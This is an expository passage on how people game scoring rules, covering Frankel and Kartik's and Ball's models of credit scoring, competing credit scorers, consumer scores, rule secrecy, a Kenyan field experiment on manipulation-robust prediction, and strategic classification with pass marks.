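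If gaming ability matters less than this, the designer should still go below the fixed point. If it matters more, the designer should commit to a weight above the fixed point, because stronger incentives make agents reveal more of the trait the designer wants to measure. For uncorrelated traits the dividing line is:

κ = 1 − (√(1 + 4m) − 1)/(2m)

The dividing line rises with the stakes, from 0.38 when m is 1 to 0.5 when m is 2 and 0.67 when m is 6. At high stakes the feature strongly reflects gaming ability, so even a designer who values that ability quite highly would want the feature to reflect it less. The spreads of the two traits do not affect the line.

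This result makes the advice about school tests less certain than the advice about search engines. Search engine companies have no obvious reason to reward a website for its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. Whether a test should reward the ability to prepare depends on how well that ability predicts later performance, which the model takes as given.

### Effort that produces something

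A designer may also value the effort itself. A firm that uses a trial project to decide who should get important work also benefits from the project, and a school may want its pupils to study regardless of what the exam reveals about them. Frankel and Kartik note that such a designer will choose a higher weight than accuracy alone would justify, possibly one above the fixed point. The fixed point stays the same, because once the work is done the designer only wants to judge it accurately.

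The value of effort need not be very large to reverse the result. Suppose k, the stakes and both standard deviations are 1, and the average gaming ability is 2. The best weight is then above the fixed point if the designer would accept more than about 0.32 of extra squared error to raise the average feature by one unit.

In that calculation, effort produces output but leaves the agent's quality unchanged. Other models let agents improve. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan study agents who can put effort into real improvement or into gaming. They characterise when an evaluation rule can steer agents towards improvement, and show that whenever some reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear one can too. Reddy, Manwani and colleagues (2026) also study decisions in which an agent's response to the rule can change the outcome the designer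 is trying to predict.

If agents can improve, the designer has to consider which kind of effort a higher weight would encourage, as well as how much information it would destroy. A lower weight on a maths test would reduce coaching in exam tricks but might also reduce how much maths students learn. The formula for the unexplained share can't be used to compare these effects, because it holds the natural level fixed.

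### Straight lines and ceilings

The comparison so far covers only linear rules, and Frankel and Kartik say that a curved rule can typically do better. They defend the restriction partly on practical grounds. Linear rules are simple, and outsiders can more easily check that a designer is keeping to one. It is also clear when one line is flatter than another, whereas one curve can be steeper than another in some places and flatter elsewhere.

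If natural levels and gaming abilities follow a joint normal distribution, or one from a wider family with similar symmetry, then the best estimate of η from agents' distorted features is a straight line. The linear fixed point therefore remains a fixed point even when the designer may use any curve. This reason for accepting the fixed-point results does not apply to the committed rule. The committed shares in the tables show what a designer can achieve with a straight line, and commitment to a better-shaped rule might achieve more.

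A lower weight can also help under nonlinear rules, and even when agents don't differ in gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik consider a feature that is either 0 or 1. High-quality agents always show a 1, and low-quality agents can all fake a 1 at the same fixed cost. Suppose half the agents are high-quality, high quality is worth 1 and low quality 0, and faking costs 0.3.

A naive designer gives a decision of 1 to agents who show a 1 and 0 to the rest. Every low-quality agent then fakes the feature, and the unexplained share is 2. A designer who re-estimates finds that half of the agents showing a 1 are high-quality and lowers the decision for that group to 0.5. Faking is still worthwhile because 0.5 is more than 0.3, so everyone keeps showing a 1 and the feature carries no information. The unexplained share at this fixed point is 1.

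Now suppose the designer commits to a decision of 0.65 when the feature is 1 and 0.35 when it is 0. The difference is only 0.3, so low-quality agents gain nothing by faking. In the best case for the designer, they stop, and the feature then identifies every agent correctly. The designer has promised not to make full use of it, but the unexplained share falls to 0.49.

Commitment helps far more here than in the linear model with uncorrelated traits. The feature has a ceiling, so agents who fake it become indistinguishable from those who don't, and lowering the weight has no effect until it is low enough to stop the faking. The change is sudden because all the low-quality agents face the same cost of faking. If their costs differed, they would stop at different weights, and the benefit would come more gradually.

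### When designers compete

A designer can use the committed weight only if agents believe it will last and no rival can gain by using a different one. A college that puts less weight on test scores than they deserve will lose some good applicants to colleges that use the scores fully. It will also do little to discourage coaching, because students take the same test for all of them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition among colleges may make admissions less accurate.

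When competition prevents lenders or colleges from committing to respond less to the feature, a regulator could improve accuracy by making them all do so. Colluding firms would also have reason to respond less.

The benefit of such an intervention depends on who games the score. With a linear rule and uncorrelated traits, even a perfectly chosen limit would reduce the unexplained share by at most about 0.04, and a regulator who misjudged k could easily lose that much. The case for intervening is stronger where poor-quality agents are the most inclined to game the score, as Frankel and Kartik suspect is true of sellers who use fake reviews. Where a score uses several features, a designer can also shift weight towards those that are harder to distort, such as the length of a borrower's credit history.

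## Credit scores and other scores built from many features

A lender who uses a regression to predict repayment from several features gives low weights to those where the amount of gaming varies most between borrowers, because they predict repayment poorly. Ball shows that a third party can usually improve on that regression by giving the lender a single number instead of the features.

In Ball's model, an intermediary such as the Fair Isaac Corporation commits to a scoring formula. Borrowers can be better at gaming some features than others, and they distort each feature by its weight in the formula times their ability to game it. The intermediary wants the lender's decision to be accurate, which would make sense for a monopolist that sells scores for a fixed share of the value they create for lenders.

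Ball assumes that borrowers who are good at gaming one feature don't tend to be worse at gaming another, and that gaming ability is uncorrelated with quality and with natural levels. The second assumption rules out the negative correlation that made commitment most valuable in the one-feature model.

### Why hiding the features can help

Suppose the two features are the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of available credit left unused. Each feature's natural level equals true quality plus independent noise. Quality, both noise terms and gaming ability for credit history have a standard deviation of 1, while gaming ability for unused credit has a standard deviation of 2. Ball uses these numbers in an example but doesn't name the features.

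A lender who sees both features and can't commit ends up with the fixed-point weights, 0.338 on history and 0.285 on unused credit. Moving a little weight from unused credit to history leads borrowers to distort unused credit less and history more. Gaming then adds less error overall, because borrowers differ more in their ability to game unused credit than history. If borrowers' distortions stayed the same, the shift would hardly change accuracy, because the regression weights were already the best ones for those data.

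A lender that sees both features can't credibly promise this change, because it would later want to move some weight back to unused credit. Showing the lender only the score prevents it from moving the weight back.

The best score has a weight of 0.350 on credit history and 0.273 on unused credit. A borrower whose history is 1 unit above average and whose unused credit is average scores 0.35 above average. So does a borrower whose history is average and whose unused credit is 1.28 units above average, so a lender who sees only the score can't tell them apart. A lender who could see their features would use weights of 0.335 and 0.289, and would place the first borrower 0.335 above average and the second 0.371 above.

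The scoring formula is public, so borrowers know exactly what they gain by distorting each feature. In practice, mortgage lenders also buy the credit reports behind the scores, which makes it harder to keep lenders to the scorer's weights.

### Why the lender follows the score

The lender can still reinterpret the score. If a score 1 point above average usually meant that quality was 1.2 points above average, the lender would multiply each score's difference from the average by 1.2. Borrowers would foresee this and distort their features as if all the published weights were 20 per cent higher. The intermediary therefore controls only the relative weights, because the lender sets their overall scale.

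Ball's *obedience condition* requires the score to be the lender's best estimate of quality given that score. For a linear score, a regression of quality on the score must therefore have a slope of 1. The intermediary loses nothing by meeting this condition, because it can publish the rescaled number that the lender would have calculated anyway.

The condition does rule out some weights the intermediary would like to use. If the lender could commit to its decision, it would choose weights of 0.332 and 0.262. If the intermediary published a score with those weights, the lender would scale differences up by about 5.5 per cent, and the lower weights would no longer restrain borrowers as intended.

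An obedient score built from one feature must either use the fixed-point weight or ignore the feature, but with two features, many pairs of weights are obedient. Because quality has a variance of 1 here, the share of that variance an obedient score leaves unexplained is 1 minus the sum of its weights. The intermediary therefore looks for the obedient pair with the largest sum.

### The conditions for the weights

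Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in a feature's natural level, g the standard deviation of gaming ability for that feature, and B the sum of all the weights. If the noise terms and gaming abilities are uncorrelated across features, and the intercept removes the average distortion, then:

unexplained share = (1 − B)² + the sum over features of (s²β² + g²β⁴)

This extends the one-feature formula to several features and adds a term, s²β², for noise in the natural levels. In Ball's solution, the weight β on each feature satisfies the following condition.

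| Arrangement | Condition for each feature |
|---|---|
| Signalling | 1 − B = s²β + g²β³ |
| Scoring | λ − B = s²β + 2g²β³ |
| Screening | 1 − B = s²β + 2g²β³ |

Under screening, where the lender commits to its decision, 1 − B is the benefit of raising a weight slightly, and the right-hand side is the extra error this causes. Each is half the corresponding change in squared error. The gaming term has a factor of 2 because a higher weight makes borrowers distort more and also passes more of each distortion into the decision. Under signalling, the lender takes borrowers' distortions as given and counts only the second effect. The one-feature equations for screening and signalling differ by the same factor of 2.

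Scoring includes both effects but must also satisfy obedience. The number λ is set so that the score meets this condition. It is above 1 (about 1.06 in the example), so every scoring weight is higher than the corresponding screening weight. A lender without commitment would want to scale up a score that used the lower screening weights.

### Underweighting and overweighting

Ball calls a feature underweighted if its weight is lower than its coefficient in a regression on the resulting data. An obedient score that underweights one feature must overweight another, because otherwise the lender would gain by scaling the whole score up. In the example, scoring overweights history (0.350, compared with 0.335 in the regression) and underweights unused credit (0.273, compared with 0.289).

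Screening has no such constraint. It gives history a weight of 0.332, slightly below the 0.335 that a regression would give, and unused credit a weight of 0.262, well below the regression's 0.292. Ball proves only that screening underweights at least one feature, though in this example it underweights both.

Scoring underweights a feature more when its ratio s³/g is lower. The ratio is 1 for history and 0.5 for unused credit, so scoring underweights unused credit more. If every feature has the same ratio, scoring and signalling give the same weights. A feature with twice as much noise as another needs eight times the spread in gaming ability to have the same ratio.

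If borrowers vary equally in their ability to game two features, scoring underweights the less noisy feature, though it still gives that feature the larger weight. Borrowers distort that feature more because it counts for more, so a small cut in its weight prevents more gaming than the same cut in the other feature's weight.

### How much commitment gains

Ball plots the weights for this example but doesn't report the unexplained shares. The figures below come from solving the conditions above.

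| Rule | Weight on history | Weight on unused credit | Error from gaming | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Naive | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.062 | 0.395 |
| Signalling | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.039 | 0.377 |
| Scoring | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.376 |
| Screening | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.031 | 0.375 |

Commitment improves accuracy very little here. Compared with signalling, scoring lowers the unexplained share by about 0.0006 and screening by about 0.002. Moving from the naive rule to signalling, which requires no commitment, lowers it by 0.018. Most of the remaining error comes from noise that would exist even if nobody gamed the features.

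The naive figure assumes a corrected intercept, as in the one-feature case. If gaming ability averaged 3 for history and 6 for unused credit, leaving the intercept uncorrected would raise the unexplained share to about 1.4.

With the same average abilities, borrowers gain more from commitment than the lender does. The average borrower's gaming cost is 0.415 under signalling, 0.408 under scoring and 0.372 under screening. Ball proves that average costs are lower under screening than under scoring whenever the noise terms and gaming abilities are uncorrelated. Borrowers who are especially good at gaming may still prefer scoring, because scoring responds more strongly to the features they distort.

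Scoring can cost borrowers more than signalling. If the average gaming ability were 6 for both features, moving from signalling to scoring would raise the average cost from 0.586 to 0.592, because scoring puts more weight on history.

### Adding a feature that borrowers can't game

Commitment matters more when the features differ more. Suppose borrowers can't game their credit history, but it is a noisy measure of quality, with s equal to 1. Unused credit would reveal quality exactly if nobody gamed it, but borrowers' ability to game it has a standard deviation of 1.

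The naive rule ignores history and puts a weight of 1 on unused credit, which leaves an unexplained share of 1. The other rules do much better under the same conditions.

| Arrangement | Weight on history | Weight on unused credit | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 0.205 | 0.590 | 0.205 |
| Scoring | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.193 |
| Screening | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.188 |

Here a score achieves about 70 per cent of the improvement that full commitment would bring. Screening puts more weight on history than signalling does, so commitment doesn't always reduce the response to every feature.

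Adding the credit history improves accuracy far more than commitment does. A score based only on unused credit is the one-feature case with a susceptibility of 1, where the unexplained share was 0.318 at the fixed point and 0.289 with commitment. Adding the history lowers the fixed-point share to 0.205, which is about four times the improvement from commitment alone. A lender who can find a feature that borrowers can't game, even a noisy one, may therefore have less need to commit to a rule.

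Ball also finds a case in which more varied gaming ability slightly improves accuracy under signalling. The noise in two features is correlated, and the second feature has a negative weight. When gaming ability for the second feature becomes more varied, the lender's mean squared error falls from 4.3167 to 4.3165, because the lender's response to the change happens to help. Under the best linear score, more varied gaming ability never improves accuracy.

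### Random and nonlinear scores

In Ball's model, an intermediary can't discourage gaming by making the weights random, because borrowers care only about the average decision they can expect. A borrower facing a weight equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 distorts as much as one facing a fixed weight of 0.3, so the randomness only adds error.

Ball proves that raising the weights is always a better way to achieve obedience than adding noise. A lender wants to scale up a score that uses the screening weights, and enough noise would remove that temptation by making the score less reliable. In the first example, the noise would need a variance of about 0.031, which would raise the unexplained share to 0.406, worse than under the naive rule.

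Random weights may work better on people who dislike risk. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an employee who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. If the employer hides how much it will reward each task, a risk-averse employee has more reason to work on both. The employee also bears more risk, but Ederer and colleagues identify settings in which hiding the rewards is still better than disclosing them.

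Nonlinear rules can beat linear ones even when agents don't mind risk. Ball gives a one-feature example where the designer accepts only two exact values and gives a very low decision to anyone who shows any other value. If the two values are 16 units apart and the upper one earns a decision 1.6 higher, an agent chooses the upper value when η + 0.1γ is above a cut-off. The further apart the values are, the less this choice depends on gaming ability γ.

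In the limit, the designer learns whether each agent's natural level η is above or below average. If natural levels are roughly normally distributed and equal true quality, this information leaves about 36 per cent of the variation in quality unexplained, however much gaming ability varies. The best linear rule leaves 77 per cent unexplained when susceptibility is 10.

Ball doesn't consider this example realistic. It requires agents to control the feature perfectly, the designer to measure it without error, and everyone to take part whatever the cost. An agent at the cut-off with a gaming ability of 2 would incur a cost of about 16 to reach either value, ten times the difference between the two decisions. Ball doesn't solve for the best nonlinear rule.

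### Competing scorers

Ball's single intermediary reasonably described American mortgage lending when FICO had about 90 per cent of the credit-scoring market and government-backed mortgages required its score. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, now accept a second score, VantageScore 4.0. All approved lenders have been able to use either score since 9 September 2026, according to the *credit scores* page of the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). VantageScore reports that its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5 per cent in September to over 20 per cent in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

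Ball leaves open whether competing intermediaries could keep any of the gains from scoring. The first example suggests why keeping them might be difficult. While borrowers respond to weights of 0.350 and 0.273, a small rival could publish a score with weights of 0.335 and 0.289, which would predict slightly better. Each lender would have a reason to switch, but if many did, borrowers would distort unused credit more and the original gains would disappear. But the rival's advantage is only about 0.0006 of the variance in quality, so lenders might not notice it.

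A lender who sees both scores could also work backwards to the features. If two different linear scores are built from the same two features, the lender can calculate both features exactly. Real credit scores use many more inputs, so a second score would reveal less, but the lender would still learn something from it that the first score doesn't show. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that the mortgage company Pennymac requires both scores for every borrower on some of its VantageScore loans.

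Mortgage lenders also have a motive that Ball's lender lacks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend on the borrower's credit score, and since 1 October 2026 they have used the same fee grid for FICO scores and VantageScores. A lender that plans to sell a loan can therefore gain by choosing whichever score brings the lower fee, even if it is less accurate. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Lenders previously had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, but these borrowers' adjusted score would still have been 46 points above their FICO score.

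The higher score may be more accurate for some borrowers, particularly if VantageScore uses relevant data that the older FICO model leaves out. But always choosing the higher of two imperfect scores also favors errors that overstate a borrower's creditworthiness, and it lets a borrower benefit from gaming only one of the scores.

Even a monopolist selling scores may not want them to be as accurate as possible. Chen and Sun (2024), in *Market for manipulable information*, model a company that sells investors scores built from signals that firms can manipulate. As in Ball's model, uncertainty about manipulation adds noise, but the average level of manipulation does no harm. Some investors care about the scores themselves because they have mandates to hold high-scoring firms, such as those with high environmental ratings. These investors give the seller a reason to inflate its scores.

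### Scores built from past purchases

Companies also score consumers on their past purchases to estimate how much they are willing to pay. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) models a consumer who buys from a sequence of firms, each of which sets its price using a score based on noisy records of earlier purchases. The consumer wants a low score, since a high one leads to higher prices, and can lower it by buying less.

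Here too, the designer benefits from committing to weights other than the most accurate ones. If firms used the most accurate weights, consumers would buy less, and their purchases would reveal less about what they were willing to pay. Firms do better with a score that gives too much weight to old purchases. Because that score is less closely related to what the consumer would pay now, prices initially respond less to it, and consumers have less reason to hide their preferences.

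Information is lost in this model because strategic buying makes purchase records less sensitive to real differences between consumers, so the noise already in the records matters more. In Ball's model, the loss comes from differences in gaming ability, which are absent here.

More accurate scores help firms charge each consumer more, so they don't necessarily benefit the people being scored. Consumers who don't know about the scores always lose from them, but those who do know can gain, because firms lower their average prices when consumers buy less. Bonatti and Cisternas find that this benefit can outweigh the harm for consumers with a high average willingness to pay.

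Consumers respond less to the current price when they can't see their own score. They take a high price as a sign that their score is high and that prices will stay high, so they expect to buy less in future and have less to gain from lowering their score. Firms take advantage of this by charging more. Liberty Street Economics' *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022) explains that consumers who know hidden scores exist can end up worse off than those who don't.

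### Hiding the formula from the people it scores

Some scorers keep their formula secret to discourage gaming. Ball leaves open whether secrecy makes scores more or less accurate. Suppose the true weight on a feature is 0.5, but everyone believes it is 0.25. Everyone then distorts the feature half as much, so differences in gaming ability add less error to the score.

Borrowers may instead disagree about the hidden weight. Suppose they are all equally good at gaming, with an ability of 2, but half believe the weight is 0.25 and the rest believe it is 0.75. The first group distorts by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so subtracting the average distortion still leaves an error for every borrower.

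In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, when the rule is hidden and people have to work it out for themselves. They define the *price of opacity* as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming. They also give a condition under which hiding the rule does add error, in which case the designer should publish it.

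Publishing the algorithm can also be worthwhile if people can improve the features a firm values. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) distinguishes features that are valuable to a firm in themselves from those that are merely correlated with what it wants. It finds cases in which the firm does at least as well by revealing its algorithm as by keeping it secret, because people then have a reason to invest in the valuable features.

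The value of keeping a scoring rule secret depends on what people believe about the rule and how they can respond to it. In one field setting, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* estimates that disclosing a rule designed to identify people by income increases its error by no more than 8 per cent of the baseline.

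## A field experiment in Kenya with a scoring rule built to withstand gaming

The 8 per cent figure comes from an early version of an experiment in Kenya in which researchers paid people according to how they used their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) put the cost of disclosure at 9.3 per cent in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the latest full version of the study. The experiment also measured how costly it was for people to change different kinds of behaviour, and tested whether a rule that allows for those costs is more accurate than one that ignores them. Björkegren and colleagues know of no earlier field test of such a rule.

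The experiment imitates *digital credit*, small loans from apps that turn data on an applicant's phone use into a credit score. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. In one reported fraud, a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered cash rewards instead.

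### Who took part and what they could earn

The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, the apps in use, battery levels and location. Every Wednesday the app offered a new "challenge", which ran until the following Tuesday. Participants could at first earn up to 250 Kenyan shillings (about $2.50) a week, and the researchers raised the maximum to 1,000 shillings in October 2019.

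In the first 19 weeks, the researchers assigned challenges at random. Some participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. Others could earn money for each unit of one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers also set the rate at random, and a few participants lost money for each unit.

In the last eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers tested complete scoring rules. For example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied the characteristic to predict, the rule that predicted it and whether participants knew the rule. Those who knew it could read the formula and try different amounts of phone use on a calculator. One formula paid 200 shillings plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every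 10 texts sent and a further 1 for every 10 texts sent in the evening.

### Estimating the cost of gaming

The method extends Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure to people whose gaming ability differs and is hidden. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each participant's natural levels from the weeks with a fixed payment.
2. Estimate the cost of changing each behaviour from how far it moved, on average, for each extra cent of reward.
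3. Estimate how much gaming ability varies, from how far individuals moved above or below that average.
4. Choose the weights and intercept that would predict best after every participant had responded to them, drawing the hidden part of each person's gaming ability at random from the estimated distribution.

Changing a behaviour by d units costs a typical participant cd²/2 cents, where c depends on the behaviour. A reward of β cents per unit leads to a change of β/c units. For texts sent, c is about 0.035, so a reward of half a cent per text leads to 14 more texts a week. The extra texts earn the participant 7.1 cents and cost 3.6 cents in effort and money. For calls made, c is 0.48, and the same reward leads to only one more call.

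| Behaviour | Cost parameter c | Change per week for each cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of calls, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Calls were harder to change than texts, and incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on somebody else. Complicated statistics, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were also harder to change than simple counts.

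Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9 per cent easier than others. Observable traits like this left most of the variation in gaming ability unexplained. Overall, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

In the third step, the researchers had to judge how much to shrink the individual estimates of gaming ability, because these also reflect ordinary week-to-week changes in phone use. Before they had any data on complete rules, they chose an amount that would make the new rule differ noticeably from the usual one.

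### Two rules for predicting income

The researchers compared this gaming-aware rule with a naive rule, which they estimated by lasso on behaviour from the fixed-payment weeks. They limited both rules to three behaviours so that participants could understand them on a small screen. The two income rules had these weights, in cents.

| Behaviour | Naive weight | Gaming-aware weight |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
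| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The gaming-aware rule puts 73 per cent less weight on texts sent but only 13 per cent less on calls. It also drops texts received in favour of evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

According to the estimated costs, a typical participant facing the naive rule would send 11 fewer texts and make about one more call. These changes would raise the payment by only about 5 cents, far less than the rule's usual error of $3.57. Yet the model predicted that disclosure would raise the error to $3.70, so most of that increase must come from a few participants whose assumed gaming ability is far above the typical level.

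### Accuracy when participants knew the rule

The error is the root mean squared difference between what the rule would pay a person and what the researchers wanted to pay, given that person's true characteristic. The last two columns average over eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status.

| Condition | Naive, income | Gaming-aware, income | Naive, all | Gaming-aware, all |
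|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-payment weeks | $3.57 | $3.58 | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted, rule disclosed | $3.70 | $3.59 | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Observed, rule hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Observed, rule disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Across all eight characteristics, the gaming-aware rule reduced the error by 11 per cent when participants knew the rule, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone the difference was 5 per cent, but the two disclosed figures are based on only 90 and 74 weekly observations, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.495). When the rules were hidden, the gaming-aware rule was about 2 per cent better overall, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.089).

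Phone use predicted some of these characteristics very poorly. Even a regression on ten behaviours explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence before anyone had a reason to game. Paying everybody the average would have produced an error of roughly $3.60 for income, close to the error of either rule. For these two characteristics, the gaming-aware rule had almost no predictive information to preserve and could help mainly by avoiding misuse.

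The overall gain may therefore come more from the other characteristics. Four of the eight described phone use, such as the number of texts a participant had sent in the first week. A naive rule for predicting past texting will presumably rely on current texting, which is the easiest behaviour to change.

The choice of characteristics also favoured a large difference. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, a criterion that was not in their original plan. The average gain might be smaller for characteristics chosen at random.

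### The price of transparency

Disclosing the naive rule raised its error by 23 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.64. Disclosing the gaming-aware rule instead would give an error of $4.13, only 9.3 per cent above that of the hidden naive rule. These increases have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so both are uncertain. Squared error, on which the unexplained share is based, rises by roughly 50 and 20 per cent.

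The 9.3 per cent combines the harm from disclosure with the benefit of a better rule. The gaming-aware rule's error was 11 per cent higher when the rule was disclosed than when it was hidden.

The cost of transparency is less certain than the difference between the rules. In a further check, Björkegren and colleagues excluded participants who had earlier earned rewards for the same behaviours that a complete rule used, because their responses had helped to set the weights. The gaming-aware rule still had a lower error than the naive rule when both were disclosed, at $4.11 compared with $4.68. But both rules had larger errors when hidden than when disclosed, so this sample shows no cost of transparency. The naive rule's hidden error was $5.12, with a standard error of $0.45.

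### How people responded

Participants changed the behaviours that were rewarded. In the single-behaviour challenges, the researchers firmly rejected the hypothesis that rewards had no effect, although many individual estimates were imprecise. For example, the number of texts sent rose by an estimated 24.5 for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1.

Under complete rules, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes were in the direction that raised the payment when people knew the rule, but 61 per cent were in the wrong direction when they knew only the characteristic. People trying to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Hiding a rule can therefore lead people to distort the wrong features, as well as to distort less.

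The data also supported the quadratic cost reasonably well, since responses to positive rewards were roughly proportional to the reward. Participants seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, but few of them faced penalties. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, as the model assumes.

Hidden differences in gaming ability were essential to the model's predictions. Björkegren and colleagues used several versions of the model to rank the disclosed rules by expected error. A version without these differences did no better than assuming that nobody would game. Including a moderate amount of variation improved the ranking, but including too much made it worse. This agrees with Frankel and Kartik's argument that gaming makes a score less informative mainly because agents differ.

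The model predicted the size of the errors less well. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed naive rules, far above the observed $4.64. For the gaming-aware rules, it predicted $4.02, much closer to the observed $4.13. The method may work mainly by steering the designer away from behaviours that some people can change very easily, which would not require precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change.

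### Simpler ways to get the same gain

The field test compared only the naive rule with the committed one, so it can't show how much of the gain came from commitment, from a corrected intercept, or from merely putting less weight on texts.

Simulations with the estimated costs suggest that some simpler methods would have done well. One was to re-estimate the naive rule after each round of gaming, which brought its accuracy close to that of the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds. This is consistent with the small value of commitment in the linear models. But further rounds reduced accuracy again, and the error in predicting intelligence eventually became larger than it had been before any re-estimation.

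A designer could also avoid the behaviours that are easiest to change. For income, a lasso that used only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change had a predicted error of $3.60 under disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the gaming-aware rule and $3.88 for an unrestricted lasso. For intelligence, the restricted lasso had a slightly higher predicted error than the unrestricted one, because the restriction also removed useful information.

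Even guesses about the costs might help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. The costs implied by their predictions correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet a rule based on these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for income, though none for intelligence.

### Short challenges and modest stakes

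Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to find easier ways of gaming a particular rule. Over several months they might share tricks or automate their texts, so a lender using this method would need to remeasure periodically how hard gaming is. Some behaviour could also become harder to sustain, since friends might soon tire of calling on request.

The rewards were similar in size to typical Kenyan digital loans, which averaged about $4.80, but much smaller than the stakes in many other scoring systems. Participants also kept their rewards, whereas borrowers have to repay their loans. The experiment did not test whether the cost stays quadratic for the larger distortions that higher stakes would bring.

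*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites two cases of gaming where more was at stake, though neither tested a rule designed to account for gaming. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who could receive social benefits, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

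A server failure forced the researchers to drop one of the experiment's last eight weeks, and a coding error slightly changed the assumed distribution of gaming ability in most of the others. They calculated that the median gaming-aware rule they used still offered 90 per cent of the improvement predicted for the corrected version.

Every rule in the experiment was linear, so a small change in behaviour led to a small change in payment, except at the upper and lower limits. Many lenders instead use a score threshold to approve or reject applications, so applicants just below it have much more reason to game the score than those far from it.

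## Pass marks and ranked places

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose measured feature is at least 10 and rejects the rest. An applicant at 9.9 can get the loan by inflating the feature by just 0.1.

Let V be the value of passing and T the pass mark. An agent with a natural level η below T needs a distortion of exactly T − η, because going past the mark costs more and brings nothing. This costs (T − η)²/(2γ), so the agent does it only if that is no more than V. In other words, the gap to the mark must satisfy:

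T − η ≤ √(2γV)

If V is 1 and gaming ability γ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1. With a mark of 10, everyone with a natural level between 9 and 10 distorts to exactly 10, and nobody else distorts. A designer who sets this mark to pass only agents with natural levels of 10 or more therefore passes everyone from 9 upwards.

Raising the mark to 11 restores the classification, because reaching 11 is just worth it for an agent at 10 but not for an agent at 9.9. However, qualified agents between 10 and 11 now have to distort to get a decision they would have received without distorting if nobody could game the feature. An agent at 10.5 loses 0.25 by distorting, and an agent at 10 loses 1, the full value of passing.

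The table shows the effect of several pass marks when natural levels are spread evenly between 8 and 12, so half the agents are qualified.

| Mark | Lowest natural level that passes | Wrong decisions | Average cost, qualified agents | Average cost, unqualified agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 25% | 0 | 0.167 |
| 10.5 | 9.5 | 12.5% | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| 10.75 | 9.75 | 6.25% | 0.070 | 0.096 |
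| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |

The total cost of gaming is the same in every row. A higher pass mark improves accuracy by shifting that cost from unqualified agents, who game the score to get something they shouldn't have, to qualified ones.

The designer needs to know both the value of passing, V, and the cost of gaming to choose the right mark. If V rose from 1 to 4, agents could close a gap of 2, and the mark would have to be 12.

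### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*, after the paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). In the paper's game, a player named Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. A player named Contestant sees the rule and can change the features at a cost. Jury wants each decision to be right for the original features. Contestant changes the features only if the cheapest way to gain acceptance costs less than acceptance is worth. Jury commits to the rule before Contestant responds, so this is screening in Ball's terms.

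Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know this can buy an attic full of unread books. Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues call such costs *separable*, meaning that the cost of presenting features y when the original features are x has the form:

max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

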